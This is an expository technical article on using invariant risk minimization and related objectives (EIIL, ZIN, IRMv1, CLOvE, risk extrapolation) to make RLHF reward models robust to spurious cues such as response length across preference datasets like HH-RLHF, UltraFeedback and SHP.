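# Invariant risk minimization across preference datasets for reward models

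## Reward models, accidental cues and the idea of training across environments

A reward model gives a prompt and a response a score meant to predict human preference. Developers of large language models use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, and the reward model learns from their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. At this last stage the reward model replaces the human judges, who could not read everything the language model writes during training, so the reward model's mistakes pass into the language model.

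Many of these mistakes come from accidental cues. If the responses people preferred also tended to be longer or more flattering, a reward model can fit its training data partly by measuring length or flattery. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a general remedy of keeping the training data divided by origin, treating each part as a separate environment, and looking for a predictor that is optimal in all of them at once. For reward models, the environments would be different preference datasets or different collection batches within one dataset. It is an open question whether this works better than training well on all the data mixed together.

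### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the preferred one. The labels come from different sources. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of what RLHF optimizes in practice, used three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human-labeled comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers from StackExchange, labeled by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 dialogue pairs in which a language model wrote one response under a prompt for good behavior and the other under a prompt for bad behavior, so no person judged them.

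The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The margin is the difference between the two rewards, and the model converts it into a probability:

$$m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, the average of $-\log \sigma(m)$ over all pairs.

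Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The margin is 0.8, the predicted probability of the observed choice is 0.69, and the loss on this pair is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the margin would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. A reward model whose margin is always zero has a loss of 0.69 on every pair. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows more generally that preference pairs can identify differences between rewards for the same prompt, but not their absolute level.

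### How length gets into the reward

The loss contains no term for why somebody preferred a response, so a reward model can lower it by using any feature that predicts the label. This includes spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but are not reasons for the preference.

Length is the best-documented candidate for an accidental cue. In the three collections above, Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. A crude reward model could use only length and always give the longer response the same margin $b$. On RLCD, its loss would be lowest when $\sigma(b) = 0.631$, or $b \approx 0.54$, which reduces the loss from 0.693 at $b = 0$ to 0.658. On WebGPT, the best choice of $b$ reduces it only to 0.687.

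Although these gains are small, length played a large part in the trained reward models. Across sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this happened because some pairs are easier to learn than others. Most pairs kept a margin near zero throughout training. The pairs that the reward model ranked correctly with confidence were mostly ones where the longer response had won, and its confident errors were mostly on pairs where the shorter one had won. A reward model can therefore rely heavily on a cue that is weak on average if everything else in the data is harder to learn.

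A spurious feature can cause trouble even if it has no bias of its own towards the preferred responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports an analysis by Moya and colleagues of direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper traces reliance on a spurious feature to two sources, an average bias in the feature itself and its correlation with the features that matter.

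The policy, the language model that writes the responses, then learns the same cue from the reward model. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy against the WebGPT reward model, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from something other than length, they grouped the outputs by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also trained a policy using length alone as the reward, up to a target, instead of the reward model. On WebGPT, this policy beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward. The judges were language models imitating human raters and may themselves be biased towards long answers, so the comparison within bins is the better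 evidence.

Length is partly a legitimate cue, since a longer answer can contain more of what the reader wanted. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of suppressing length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favor the longer response. Corrections can also overshoot, leaving a model biased against longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between a wrong and a correct answer to school mathematics problems, with the correct answer either concise (171 words on average) or padded to about 477 words. Padding should make no difference, but an older model chose the correct answer far more often when it was padded, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, chose it less often.

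Singhal and colleagues discarded WebGPT pairs until long and short responses won equally often at every length difference. The correlation between length and reward fell to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, where chance is 50%. On RLCD, the same method left the correlation at 0.62. Another weakness of removing a cue by hand is that someone has to identify it first. Besides length, current reward models are affected by flattery, a confident tone, the position of an answer and the style of a particular language model. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that such features are correlated, so pressure against one moves the policy towards the others.

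### Comparing sources instead of mixing them

Invariance methods need a record of where each preference pair came from, but they don't need a list of accidental cues. Pooled training, also called empirical risk minimization, discards that record and minimizes the average loss on all sources mixed together.

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can do well by looking at the ground, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. Grass predicts "cow" in both, but with different strength, while the shape of the animal predicts it equally well in each. Shuffling the two collections together removes that difference. A cue whose predictive strength changes between sources is suspect, and one whose strength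 stays the same may be a real reason for the label. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) says only that stable correlations are more likely to be the true ones.

The principle comes from causal statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) started from the fact that a quantity's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same when anything else in the system changes, provided that nobody interferes with the quantity itself. They used this invariance to search for causes. Their procedure fits a regression on each subset of the measured variables and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in every environment. It then reports as causes the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

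Searching over subsets of variables works for a table with a moderate number of meaningful columns, such as gene activity measurements. It does not work for pixels or text, where no column corresponds to "shape of a cow" or "answers the question", and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of columns. The goal of IRM is instead to learn a representation on which one predictor is optimal in every environment. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) credit this change, from selecting variables to searching over continuous transformations, with extending the idea to problems where the causes are hidden in raw data. In practice, a penalty on each environment's gradient approximates the condition, and related objectives compare losses or gradients between environments.

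A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what there is to detect. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. Pooled training gives $X_2$ a large weight because that lowers the error in both environments, but the predictor then fails wherever the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ breaks. The only sign of this problem in the training data is the small gap between 0.91 and 0.95, which could easily be mistaken for noise when there are few examples.

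### What has to stay fixed and what has to vary

This approach assumes that the relationships that matter for the task are the same in all environments and that the spurious ones differ between them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM in text classification, states both assumptions.

For preference data, the labeling rule given the real reasons for preference must stay the same across environments. A labeling rule is the probability that a given pair is labeled one way, as determined by a source's annotators, instructions and noise. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) writes the condition as $P(Y \mid \Phi^*(X))$ being equal across environments, where $\Phi^*$ extracts the right features. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the average of $Y$ given its causes stay the same, and allow the amount of noise around it to vary. For a label with only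 two values, their condition is no weaker, because the average of such a label is its probability, and noise shifts it. Suppose 90% of careful readers would prefer answer A to answer B. If annotators in one source mark the wrong box 10% of the time, A wins with probability 0.82, and the margin that minimizes the loss is 1.52. If annotators in another source do so 25% of the time, the probability is 0.70 and the best margin is 0.85. The assumption therefore fails even though both groups have the same preferences.

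People also want different things. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive, while untrained users neither ask about such topics nor like jargon. If two datasets had different shares of experts, the preference for jargon would differ between them for a good reason, and a method that discards whatever varies would discard it. Length may also be worth more in one collection than in another. The longer response wins 55.7% of the time in one and 63.1% in another, which suggests that length is a spurious feature, but the collections also cover different tasks and got their labels in different ways.

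The assumption that spurious relations vary across environments can also fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a spurious feature looks invariant when the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors. If the environments are identically distributed, as random halves of one dataset are, the method of Peters and colleagues identifies no causes. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable does make the environments differ, but Arjovsky and colleagues caution that it can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance being sought. In preference data, the need for spurious relations to vary tends to conflict with the need for the causal relation to stay the same. Sources different enough for accidental cues to relate differently to preference will often also have different annotators and instructions.

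Invariant training cannot remove some unwanted cues even when both assumptions hold. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, annotators systematically reward flattery. If they do so to the same degree in every source, flattery is a stable cause of the label, and an invariant reward model will keep rewarding it. Comparing sources can separate the features that influence annotators from those that merely occur alongside them, but it cannot determine which features should influence annotators.

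A dialogue between two students at the end of the original IRM paper gives a reason to think that pooled training may be good enough for reward models. One student observes that when people label data by looking at the input, the input causes the label, and the probability of a label given the full input is then often stable across environments. Pooled training has a good chance of succeeding on such problems. Preference labels are of this type because annotators read both responses before they choose. According to the dialogue, the argument weakens when data are scarce, when the model lacks capacity, or when the environments cover different regions of the input space. Prompts and responses differ a great deal between preference datasets, so experiments are needed to determine whether pooled training is good enough for reward models.

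### Two kinds of accuracy

Such experiments should measure out-of-distribution accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs the reward model ranks correctly on data from a source not used in training. The usual measure is accuracy on held-out pairs from a training source, but these have the same accidental cues as the training pairs, so a model that relies on those cues scores higher. For example, the rule "longer is better" ranks 63.1% of pairs correctly on RLCD and 55.7% on WebGPT, but it would do worse than chance on a source whose annotators mostly chose the shorter answer.

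In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) divide the features of a response into spurious and generalizable ones. The true reward depends only on the generalizable features. A reward model that has learned the spurious features ranks responses well as long as those features accompany the preferred responses, but its accuracy drops sharply on data where they don't.

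Optimizing a policy creates this kind of data. Training searches for responses with high reward, which may not resemble the ones annotators compared. Longer responses in the collected pairs may often have had more content, but a policy can add length without adding content. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that predictions for unseen text are only safe if the relevant features occur in the data in all their combinations, and that when two features are perfectly correlated, no amount of data will separate their effects. A reward model trained on hardly any long, empty answers can have excellent held-out accuracy and still score such answers highly.

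RLHF normally penalizes the policy for moving far from its starting point, which limits the drift but doesn't stop it. When Singhal and colleagues tripled that penalty, answers on WebGPT still grew from 100 tokens to 120, and much of the gain in reward disappeared. Out-of-distribution accuracy is an imperfect guide to how a reward model will hold up during RLHF, because the responses in an unfamiliar dataset come from other writers and prompts but usually haven't been optimized against that model.

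## Ways to divide preference data into environments

An invariance method can divide preference pairs into environments using any record of their origin, such as the dataset, collection batch or prompt topic. This choice determines which cues look unstable and whether the labeling rule has a reasonable chance of staying the same across environments. Three widely used datasets, HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and SHP, offer different options because they were built in very different ways.

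### The making of three preference datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and did not filter workers by agreement. Its researchers later agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

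The collection had three stages, each with different language models behind the interface:

- The base stage used a model that behaved much like one prompted with examples of good dialogue. It produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.
- The rejection-sampling stage generated several candidates per reply, usually 16, and used a reward model trained on the base data to select among them. It added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons.
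- The online stage used models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. It added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no harmlessness data.

UltraFeedback's labels come from OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than from people. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, took 63,967 prompts from six public collections and, for each prompt, drew four language models at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which yielded 340,025 preference pairs. To try to keep a model family's writing style from becoming an accidental cue, the pool includes weaker and stronger models from the same family, so that the style accompanies both good and bad answers.

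Stanford built the SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) dataset from Reddit. People wrote both the questions and the answers, and the labels come from votes. Early comments collect votes by being visible for longer, so a pair enters the dataset only if the later comment has the higher score. This gives 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits (topic forums). Voters could see the current score, and a high score attracts further votes, so their judgments were not independent.

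### A pooled mixture

Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, on all three sources plus a fourth. The mixture has 749,702 pairs: 340,025 from UltraFeedback, 198,556 from SHP, 118,263 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 92,858 from OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. They kept only SHP pairs in which the winner's score was more than twice the loser's, with at most five pairs per post.

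They also trained a version on UltraFeedback alone. The full mixture raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.0% on Anthropic's data, from 66.8% to 74.0% on the summaries and from 68.4% to 73.7% on SHP. On WebGPT, which neither version was trained on, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The 409,677 extra pairs therefore helped on the datasets they came from but hardly at all on a new one. We would expect this if the model mostly learned patterns specific to those datasets, although WebGPT's labels may also be too noisy for any reward model to do much better.

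Anyone who wanted to use the four sources as environments would first have to deal with a detail of UltraRM's loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - d\big).$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two responses' ratings, rescaled to at most 1. Cui and colleagues set it to zero for datasets that have only rankings, such as Anthropic's. A reward model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on an Anthropic pair but 1.31 on a pair with $d = 1$. An objective that compares losses between sources would penalize this difference even though it comes from the training recipe.

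### What each division changes

The table compares five ways of dividing preference data. The last one, in which an algorithm forms the groups, needs no record of origin.

| Division | Example | What changes between environments | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole datasets | HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, SHP | Prompts, writers, annotators, instructions, noise | Little beyond the task of ranking two responses |
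| Collection batches | The three stages of HH-RLHF | Response-generating policy; partly the workers and their prompts | Interface and instructions, within the helpfulness data |
| Topics | SHP's 18 subreddits | Questions, commenters, voters, local norms | The rule that turns votes into labels |
| Prompt domains | UltraFeedback's six prompt collections | Prompts, and the guidance for the responding models | GPT-4 as annotator, its scoring guide, the pool of 17 models |
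| Inferred groups | Two groups chosen by an algorithm | Whatever makes a reference model fit one group differently from the other | Nothing by design |

Treating each dataset as an environment lets accidental cues vary the most, but the labeling rule also varies between datasets. Even a single dataset, HH-RLHF, contains one rule for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. Pooled training can handle conflicting rules if the input shows which one applies. A reward model trained on the mixture learned both, presumably because the conversation usually does show this.

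Collection batches look more promising because the instructions stay the same while the language models change, so dividing by batch is close to treating the response-generating policy as the environment. But HH-RLHF's stages differ in more than the model. Harmlessness comparisons make up about half of the base stage, 4% of the second and none of the third, so only the helpfulness data are comparable. Bai and colleagues also caution that the pool of workers changed and probably improved during the project, and that experienced workers may have steered towards more esoteric conversations.

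Later stages also contain better responses, which are harder to tell apart. When Bai and colleagues restricted the test to pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. The loss could therefore be higher in later stages even if every worker applied the same rule throughout. V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss, would then penalize a difference unrelated to spurious features.

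Dividing by topic gives more environments than the other recorded divisions, and IRM's guarantees require a minimum number of environments. SHP's subreddits range from 3,041 pairs on social science to 62,888 on engineering, so estimates for the small ones will be much noisier. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) treats four of the subreddits (academia, baking, engineering and philosophy) as separate domains.

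Stanford warns that a model trained on one subreddit will do poorly on an unrelated one, for example when it moves from cooking to cars. Such a failure could mean that the model learned accidental cues, but it could equally mean that it learned nothing about cars or that the two communities value different things. Users of the history forum, for instance, expect answers to cite sources, while most SHP comments cite nothing. If citations win votes only on that forum, an invariance method may discard them, as it would the medical experts' jargon.

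UltraFeedback's prompt collections come closest to holding the annotator fixed, because GPT-4 scored every response with the same guide. But Cui and colleagues told the responding models to follow different principles depending on the prompt's source, so the style of the responses may change along with the prompts. Some collections also come with reference answers, which make honesty easier to judge. Using a single annotator has a drawback too, because comparing prompt domains will not expose any bias that GPT-4 shows in all of them, such as favoring long answers.

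### Letting an algorithm find the environments

Some datasets have no useful record of origin, and the available records may not separate the cues that matter. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed inferring the environments from the pooled data. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on all the data. This reference model should ideally rely on a spurious feature.
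2. Freeze the reference model and give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities until the reference model violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible.
3. Freeze the assignment and train a new model from scratch, using an objective that takes the two environments into account.

The second step measures the violation with the penalty from IRMv1, the practical form of IRM. The penalty depends on how quickly an environment's loss would change if all the model's outputs were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. If the model is optimal for that environment, this rate of change is zero.

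The crude reward model that uses only length illustrates how the algorithm would divide preference pairs. On RLCD, where the longer response wins 63.1% of the time, this model fits best when it gives the longer response a margin of 0.54. For a pair with margin $m$, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is $-m(1-\sigma(m))$, which is −0.20 when the longer response won and +0.34 when the shorter one won. Weighted by how often they occur, these slopes cancel over the whole dataset. The split that most strongly violates invariance therefore puts every pair that the longer response won in one environment and the rest in the other. Because length then predicts the winner in every pair of the first environment and in none of the second, an invariance objective would strongly penalize relying on it.

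Creager and colleagues proved more generally that when a reference model uses only the spurious feature, the worst-case split separates examples where that feature agrees with the label from examples where it does not.

EIIL outperformed pooled training on some image and text benchmarks. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and most training images show water birds on water and land birds on land. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 60.3% with pooled training, 78.7% with EIIL, and 84.6% with a method that knew the true groups. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, the corresponding figures were 61.6%, 67.0% and 69.8%. In both experiments, the third step minimized the loss of the worse environment instead of using IRM. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with known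 groups, which someone without environment labels may not have.

EIIL depends on the reference model learning the spurious feature rather than the real one. Creager and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits in which color was the spurious feature and shape the real one. When they mislabeled fewer than 10% of the images, shape predicted the labels better than color did, so the reference model learned shape. Training on the pooled data then did well and EIIL failed. The same could happen if the reference model is a good reward model. The second step would separate the pairs where annotators followed the real reasons for preference from those where they did not, and the third would treat those reasons as spurious. The group where annotators did not follow them could be large, since UltraRM misranks between 26% and 35% of pairs on its four test sets, and some of those pairs will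 reflect careless labels or unusual tastes.

### Why some outside information is necessary

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that no algorithm can solve this problem in general from inputs and labels alone. Their example has two features and a label, each with two possible values. In the pooled data, the first feature matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85%. Two different histories could have produced these data:

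| | First feature matches the label | Second feature matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| The first feature is the real one | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| The second feature is the real one | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments |

With equal numbers of examples from each environment, both histories give the same pooled distribution. An algorithm given only the pooled data must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one. The environment labels make the stable feature easy to identify. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pooled data, another process can generate the same distribution with different invariant features.

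On the usual colored digits, where color is the spurious feature, EIIL reached 67.2% accuracy on the shifted test data, against 14.5% for pooled training. Another test of EIIL used a version in which color was the real feature and shape was spurious. There, EIIL's accuracy was 17.8%, against 80.1% for pooled training and 84.7% for IRM with the true environments. EIIL's success on the usual version depended on the assumption that the feature the reference model relies on is the spurious one.

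Later methods also need assumptions. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) alternates between inferring environments and training an invariant model, so that each step can improve the other. Its conditions for useful environments hold under the assumption that the data were generated according to a particular graphical model.

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses side information $Z$, such as the time or place at which somebody collected an example. It learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns examples to environments, and it succeeds under two conditions. First, once the real features $X_v$ are known, the environment must say nothing more about the label:

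$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v),$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the label $Y$. This must hold for every division that $Z$ allows. Second, for each spurious feature, at least one such division must change its relationship with the label. In an experiment on identifying land cover from satellite data, location was better side information than climate, with 66.1% accuracy in an unseen region against 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate carrying information about the land cover itself, which breaks the first condition.

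EIIL also breaks it, because its assignment can differ for every example, so it can encode the label. In the RLCD example, anyone who knows a pair's environment and which response is longer also knows which response won.

The first condition rules out dividing the data by several variables that come with it. The ratio of votes in SHP, the rating gap in UltraFeedback and the strength of preference that HH-RLHF's workers reported all come from the judgment that the reward model is supposed to predict. Annotator identity is unsuitable whenever annotators disagree about what makes a response good, because it then affects the label directly. The prompt's source, the collection date and the policy that generated the responses are better candidates, provided that they affect the label only through the text and the same kind of people judge the text in every environment.

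### Traces of the collection process in reward models

If collection details left no trace in the text, a reward model could not exploit them and dividing the data by them would achieve little. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, provide evidence that they do leave traces. They studied two datasets in which people held conversations with language models and judged the responses:

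- The PRISM dataset, which is unrelated to the training method of the same name, has about 1,400 users and 57,900 preference pairs. In the first turn of a conversation, users rated up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models. The winning model then wrote both responses in each later turn.
- COMMUNITY has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs in the English-language subset they used. A single language model wrote all four responses at every turn, and users chose the best.

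For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models with one billion parameters on different subsets of users. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of them and held out from the other five. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is the average probability that a reward model gives to the correct choice when it has trained on the pair, minus the average when it has not. A pair with averages of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.5, which means the reward models get it right mainly because they have seen it. Accuracy was best after one pass through the data, but they trained for three to make memorization easier to see.

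Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict these memorization scores from differences between the two responses, including length, emotion, politeness and flattery, and from information about users and language models. The network explained 39% of the variation in the scores on the PRISM dataset and 33% on COMMUNITY. To compare groups of features, they calculated how much each group changed the prediction on average.

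On the PRISM dataset, the identity of the language model that wrote each response mattered most, with an average contribution of 0.45, ahead of the gap between the user's ratings (0.25) and the length and complexity of the responses (0.20). The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they must have picked up differences in the writing. They did badly on unseen pairs in which a usually unpopular language model had won, and learned these exceptions only by training on them. Still, identity at least partly reflected what users preferred, because the reward models' ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' ranking.

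On COMMUNITY, the rating gap, estimated from prompts that several users had answered, ranked first (0.47). User characteristics ranked second (0.19), mostly because the reward models poorly predicted unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or topics. Unlike the others, though, about nine in ten of its members came from a second wave of recruitment. They concluded that the reward models had memorized the collection wave, but they measured education. The second wave was designed to recruit less educated people, so education and collection wave can hardly be separated.

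In both datasets, the reward models tended to favor longer and more complex responses on unseen pairs, and memorized the cases where the simpler response had won. Verhoeven and colleagues describe all these results as associations rather than causes, and the estimate for each pair is noisy because it comes from five held-out runs. In a smaller check on the PRISM dataset with three-billion-parameter reward models, the groups of features ranked in almost the same order.

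The study matters for invariance methods mainly because it shows that reward models learn details of how the data was collected, even when they are given no record of those details. A random split of the pairs would hide this problem, so Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out whole user groups or response models. They did not train with an invariance objective, though, so their results cannot show whether using batches as environments would produce a better reward model.

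The PRISM dataset also suits such an objective better than COMMUNITY does. In PRISM's first turns, the same user judges responses from several language models, so the policy varies while the judge stays the same. In COMMUNITY, one language model wrote all the responses in both waves, while the people, their prompts, and their choices changed. If the less educated users want different answers, a reward model trained to be invariant across the waves could ignore the preferences that the second wave was meant to add.

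## Invariance objectives written for pairwise preference losses

Once every preference pair is labeled with its environment, a training objective can compare environments. IRMv1 compares the reward scale that best fits each one, V-REx compares losses, and two gradient-matching methods, Fish and Fishr, compare gradients. All four were designed for models that predict from a single input. A reward model is trained on the difference between two scores, which simplifies the formulas but removes part of what some of them measured. The formulas below treat each source as one environment.

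### From IRM to IRMv1

A reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, the reward head, which turns the final hidden state (a long list of numbers) into one score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this design. Write $h(x,y)$ for the hidden state and $u$ for the weights of the head. Then

$$r(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y),\qquad m=u\cdot d,\qquad d=h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l).$$

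Fitting the head is therefore logistic regression on differences between hidden states. Let $L_e$ be the average Bradley–Terry loss in environment $e$. The IRM problem of Arjovsky and colleagues has two levels:

$$\min_{h,\,u}\ \sum_e L_e(u,h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\in\arg\min_{\bar u}L_e(\bar u,h)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires that replacing the shared head with one fitted to a single source would not lower the loss on that source. Checking this exactly would require fitting a separate head for every source each time the language model changes.

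Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the shared head. The distance between the shared head and each environment's best head works poorly as a penalty because it is discontinuous. As a spurious feature shrinks in the representation, the best head gives it a larger weight to compensate, so the distance drops to zero only when the feature has vanished completely. The gradient has no such jump, but shrinking the representation and enlarging the head can reduce the penalty without changing any prediction. They therefore fixed the head, and proved that for linear models it is enough to multiply the output by a single number $w=1$ and differentiate with respect to it.

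For a reward model, multiplying all rewards by $w$ multiplies every margin by $w$:

$$L_e(w)=\mathbb E_e[-\log\sigma(wm)],\qquad \frac{dL_e}{dw}=-\mathbb E_e\big[(1-\sigma(wm))\,m\big].$$

At $w=1$ this gives

$$g_e=-\mathbb E_e\big[(1-\sigma(m))\,m\big],\qquad \text{IRMv1:}\quad \min_r\ \frac1K\sum_e\big(L_e+\lambda g_e^2\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of sources and $\lambda$ the penalty weight. A negative $g_e$ means that larger margins would lower the loss on source $e$, so the reward model is underconfident there. A positive $g_e$ means that it is overconfident. The penalty needs only the margins, which training computes anyway.

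### A test of scale, and its relation to calibration

With preference pairs, the IRMv1 penalty depends only on reward margins, so adding the same amount to the rewards of both responses leaves it unchanged, even if the amount differs between sources. The penalty therefore measures only whether one scale, or temperature, fits every source. In ordinary classification, misestimating how common a class is in one environment also affects the penalty.

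The scale has no effect on which response ranks higher, so the penalty can improve out-of-distribution accuracy only indirectly, if the easiest way to make one scale suit all sources is to stop using a cue whose strength varies among them. A reward model that gives every response the same score is useless but also has zero penalty, and only the loss term counts against this solution.

Testing the scale is a weak form of testing calibration. A model is calibrated if its predictions come true as often as their probabilities imply. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give the example of patients to whom a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on a spurious feature. For a reward model, the corresponding check is whether annotators prefer the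 higher-scored response equally often in every source when the margin is 2.2, which implies a probability of 0.9. Wald and colleagues also prove that a classifier calibrated in every environment is invariant, and that a single adjustment to an invariant classifier's outputs makes it calibrated in every environment.

To see how IRMv1 falls short of this, let $c=1$ if the reward model ranks a pair correctly and $c=0$ otherwise, and let $q=\sigma(|m|)$ be its confidence. The gradient becomes

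$$-g_e=\mathbb E_e\big[\,|m|\,(c-q)\,\big].$$

Calibration requires $c-q$ to average zero at every level of confidence, whereas IRMv1 requires only one weighted average over all levels to be zero. For example, suppose half the pairs in a source have margins of size 1 and the other half have margins of size 2, so that the confidences are 73.1% and 88.1%. If the reward model ranks 83.1% of the pairs in each half correctly, it is underconfident by 10 points in the first half and overconfident by 5 in the second. Weighted by margin size, these errors cancel, and the penalty is zero.

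Wald and colleagues propose a stricter penalty, CLOvE, which adds up the following quantity over environments:

$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-q_i)(c_j-q_j)\,k(q_i,q_j).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, and $k$ is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two confidences are. For suitable kernels, the sum is zero only under perfect calibration. If we replace $k$ with $|m_i||m_j|$, the formula becomes $g_e^2$, so IRMv1 is the same penalty with a kernel too simple to detect most errors. CLOvE also needs only margins and labels, so it would be easy to compute for a reward model. But a constant reward satisfies it too, because each response wins half the time when the two are in random order.

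*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example in which the IRMv1 test is too weak. The real cue agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training environments, while the spurious cue agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Of all predictors with zero IRMv1 penalty, the one with the lowest training loss still uses the spurious cue. When that cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time, this predictor has a squared-error loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for pooled training and 0.18 for a predictor that meets the full IRM condition. Wald and colleagues show that CLOvE recovers the right predictor on this type of problem.

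### Comparing losses

Risk extrapolation (REx) methods ignore the scale and compare the losses themselves. They build on a simpler idea, minimizing the loss on whichever source is worst. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) studied this as group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The worst loss is also the largest weighted average of the losses when the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the method protects against any mixture of the training sources. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, its solutions are also solutions of pooled training with the sources reweighted, and that no such reweighting removes a spurious cue that helps in every source.

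*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) allows negative weights, down to some limit $-\gamma$. This gives minimax REx:

$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\ \lambda_e\ge-\gamma}\ \sum_e\lambda_eL_e=(1+K\gamma)\max_eL_e-\gamma\sum_eL_e.$$

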